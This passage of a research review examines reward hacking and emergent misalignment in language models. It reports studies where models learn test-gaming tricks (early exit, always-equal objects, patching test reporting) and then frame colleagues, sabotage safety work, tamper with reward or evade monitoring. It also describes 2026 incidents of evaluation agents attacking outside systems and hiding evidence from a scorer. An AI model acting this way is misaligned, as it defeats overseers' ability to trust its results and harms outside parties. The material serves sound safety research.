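Marks's case would be stronger if tools that did well on planted flaws also found accidental ones. To check this, researchers could rank auditing tools on test models, record the ranking, and then use the tools on new models before release. Users and outside researchers would later find some of the faults that the audits had missed. If the top-ranked tools had caught more of the faults than the others, the score would have measured something useful. Older incidents, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, make a weaker test because an auditing agent may have read about them during training.

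Ngo's case would be stronger if the ranking failed to predict which tools found accidental faults, or if success rates kept rising while audits of new models got no better. An advance that the score did not reflect would also support him. For example, researchers might find a better explanation of how models come to conceal their aims, and realise that none of the planted flaws resembled real concealment. If those researchers had ignored the auditing score, and people who followed it had dismissed their work, the metric would have done the harm he predicts.

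## What models learn from being rewarded for the wrong behaviour

A flawed criterion may make a model behave badly on tasks other than the one being scored. If the retailer rewards its assistant for promising refunds that customers aren't due, the assistant will probably promise more of them. It might also start deceiving staff or ignoring instructions in work that nobody scored. Several research groups have tested whether bad behaviour spreads in this way, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that may be examples of it.

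### Emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) traces the finding to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that bad behaviour spread in a similar way after they trained models on examples of gaming harmless tasks. Those models copied written examples of cheating, so the experiment did not show what happens when a model learns that cheating is rewarded.

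MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied that case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the two ways the model learned about the cheats. In one version, the prompt described them. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on invented articles and papers describing them, a technique called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The model then practised on programming tasks where three cheats worked. It could end the program before any test ran, return an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with, or add a file that changes how the testing software reports results.

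The models that learned to cheat went on to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, worked most reliably of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. The tasks came from Anthropic's own training environments, but the researchers gave the models the knowledge of the cheats. The experiment therefore shows what can follow once a model cheats, but provides less evidence about how often ordinary training leads to cheating.

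### Two replications

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When information about the cheats came only from documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

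The researchers then gave the models six tests of misbehaviour. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain a larger role by falsely accusing a human colleague of a compliance violation. The table shows all the runs in which models learned to cheat from documents, but only the runs with the most misbehaviour among those where the prompt described the cheats.

| Model | Source of knowledge | Average over all tests | Framed a colleague |
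|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

The misbehaviour did spread, but inconsistently. Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague, and two runs of the same model differed on that test by 26 percentage points. The largest GPT-OSS model barely changed, and in a variant that combined documents with prompts, it misbehaved significantly less than before. The document training had already made two of the four models worse before they practised any cheating.

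Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in another openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. The runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combination of ten measures of misbehaviour. When the training prompt permitted cheating, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

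Golechha and colleagues had tested inoculation and seen no such benefit. Misbehaviour was highest in the runs whose prompts allowed or requested cheating. But they ran each wording only once, on their smallest model, and results varied a great deal between runs. Jose and Stastny's repeated runs are better evidence, though they cover only one model and one set of problems.

### Why permission might help

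Developers can't always find and close a loophole, and punishing a model when a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to evade the monitor, as Wong and colleagues found. Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions to match the behaviour being rewarded. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes one such instruction: "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." The retailer could likewise add "in this exercise, promise a refund to anyone who asks" to its training prompts while its judge still overrates such promises, then remove the sentence before customers use the assistant.

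Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that a model which cheats on request does not have to learn to cheat unasked. This could work as follows in a simple case where the model either cheats, with probability *p*, or doesn't. Training it to imitate an example of cheating raises its log-odds of cheating in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model rarely cheats unasked, with *p* at 2%, then 1 − *p* is 0.98. If the prompt has already raised *p* to 90%, 1 − *p* is only 0.10, so training changes the model less, and part of what it learns may depend on the instruction being there.

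If this is right, prompts that elicit more cheating before training should protect the model better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the prompts elicited any cheating from the untrained model, but they still protected it, so the explanation is incomplete.

Those experiments trained models to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning. In one, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, perhaps because it learned how to lay out code and follow instructions without learning to cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The method was also sensitive to wording. To prevent sycophancy in a mathematics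 task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Another explanation, from Jose and Stastny, is that the text models first learn from presumably links reward hacking with untrustworthy AI in general. Rewarding a forbidden cheat may then strengthen other untrustworthy behaviour too, while rewarding a permitted one need not. In their experiment, the inoculated models still learned to cheat, and the prompt only kept other misbehaviour from developing, so the retailer would still have to repair its judge.

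If permission works by changing what cheating implies, a model that already considered cheating acceptable might not need a prompt permitting it. To test this, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then defended this view, even when challenged in debate. But after the model learned to cheat, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, all higher than the five runs without them. Chance alone would produce that ordering about 0.8% of the time (1 in 126). What a model says about a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn when training rewards that behaviour.

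Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour intact but hidden. A separate paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, reports that models trained this way rarely misbehaved by default, but did when prompted with "You are evil". Even an instruction to write secure code brought back some of the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording, so the retailer could not rely on blocking messages that resemble its training prompt.

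### Grader preferences in ordinary training

All of these researchers set out to make models cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines training that OpenAI ran to make its o3 model more capable. The paper tests whether the model acted on what it believed its grader would reward, even against the wishes of users or developers.

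The researchers made two copies of the same model. They trained one on documents implying that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and they trained the other on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The *grader gap* is

rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the leadership prefers it.

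If the first copy used the style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Opposed preferences matter because merely mentioning a style in the documents might make a model use it more.

The gap tended to grow from early to late o3 training, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

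As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a GPT-OSS model that others had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the method, but the o3 versions had not yet gone through safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. Released models do still game their instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of eight settings, five of which did not involve coding.

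### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI had never meant to release that model, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

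The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could exploit the given flaw. An agent could score on these tasks only by cheating, much like the model in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August, after two of its staff and one person from the AI safety group Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these agents joined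 the attack, and METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The order of events supports METR's reading. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected flag for any task, so they had little use for an answer key. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. Over the following days, they put much of their effort into finding ways to fool that check or hide the evidence. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

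The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

METR did not establish whether earlier training had caused this behaviour, because its investigation did not cover incidents from training. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack, and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged investigators of such incidents to ask whether specific reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

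### Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have relied so much on what they wrote.

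The assessment identifies *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, which means pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Both faults were most serious in Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

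Anthropic also searched its training for a cause of the recklessness and found no definitive one. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations based on the recent incidents, which the model never did before this training. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. It appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave.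 The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in the models involved in those incidents.

### Competing explanations

Models may have learned to seek the score itself. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. This would explain why OpenAI's agents kept investigating the scorer when they already had the flags, and why Hacker-Opus behaved well when it saw no grader. Højmark and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they changed what the model believed about its grader and its behaviour changed accordingly. That evidence seems to conflict with Turner's view that trained models do not aim for reward, although a model might seek a grader's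 approval only as a means to something else.

Score-seeking does not explain everything. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task. Such an agent would have no obvious reason to risk its own task for the group, unless it expected to benefit from what the others learned. A wish for a high score also does not explain why a model would frame a colleague in a scenario where nothing suggests it is being scored.

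A model may instead have learned a habit of taking shortcuts, without considering reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. Some of Golechha and colleagues' models worked towards an honest solution in their written reasoning and then cheated anyway, which looks more like a memorised routine than a plan. How far such habits spread seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on examples, GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new programming problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A habit could explain why a model repeats tricks on similar tasks, but it does not explain well why a model would spend days on organised research into an unfamiliar scorer.

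The models may also have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. This explanation best fits Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Misunderstanding explains little about OpenAI's agents, which knew that the attack was outside their tasks, or about Mythos 5, which continued as the evidence against its story grew.

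None of these three accounts explains why a sentence permitting cheating reduces other misbehaviour even though the model still learns the same cheats. The link between cheating and untrustworthy AI explains this, and also the framed colleague. But it predicts misbehaviour with or without a grader, and Hacker-Opus did not show that pattern. The models, their earlier safety training and the tests all differed between these experiments, so to compare the explanations, researchers would need to train the same model with and without permission, then test each version with and without a visible grader.

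The explanations also call for different remedies. Clearer instructions about what is off limits would help a model that misunderstands its task, but a score-seeking model might follow them only while it expected the grader to check. For a score-seeking model, the retailer would have to remove the loopholes and impossible tasks that reward cheating. The retailer would also need to test the assistant in situations where misbehaviour would visibly raise its score, because a model like Hacker-Opus could pass the other tests.
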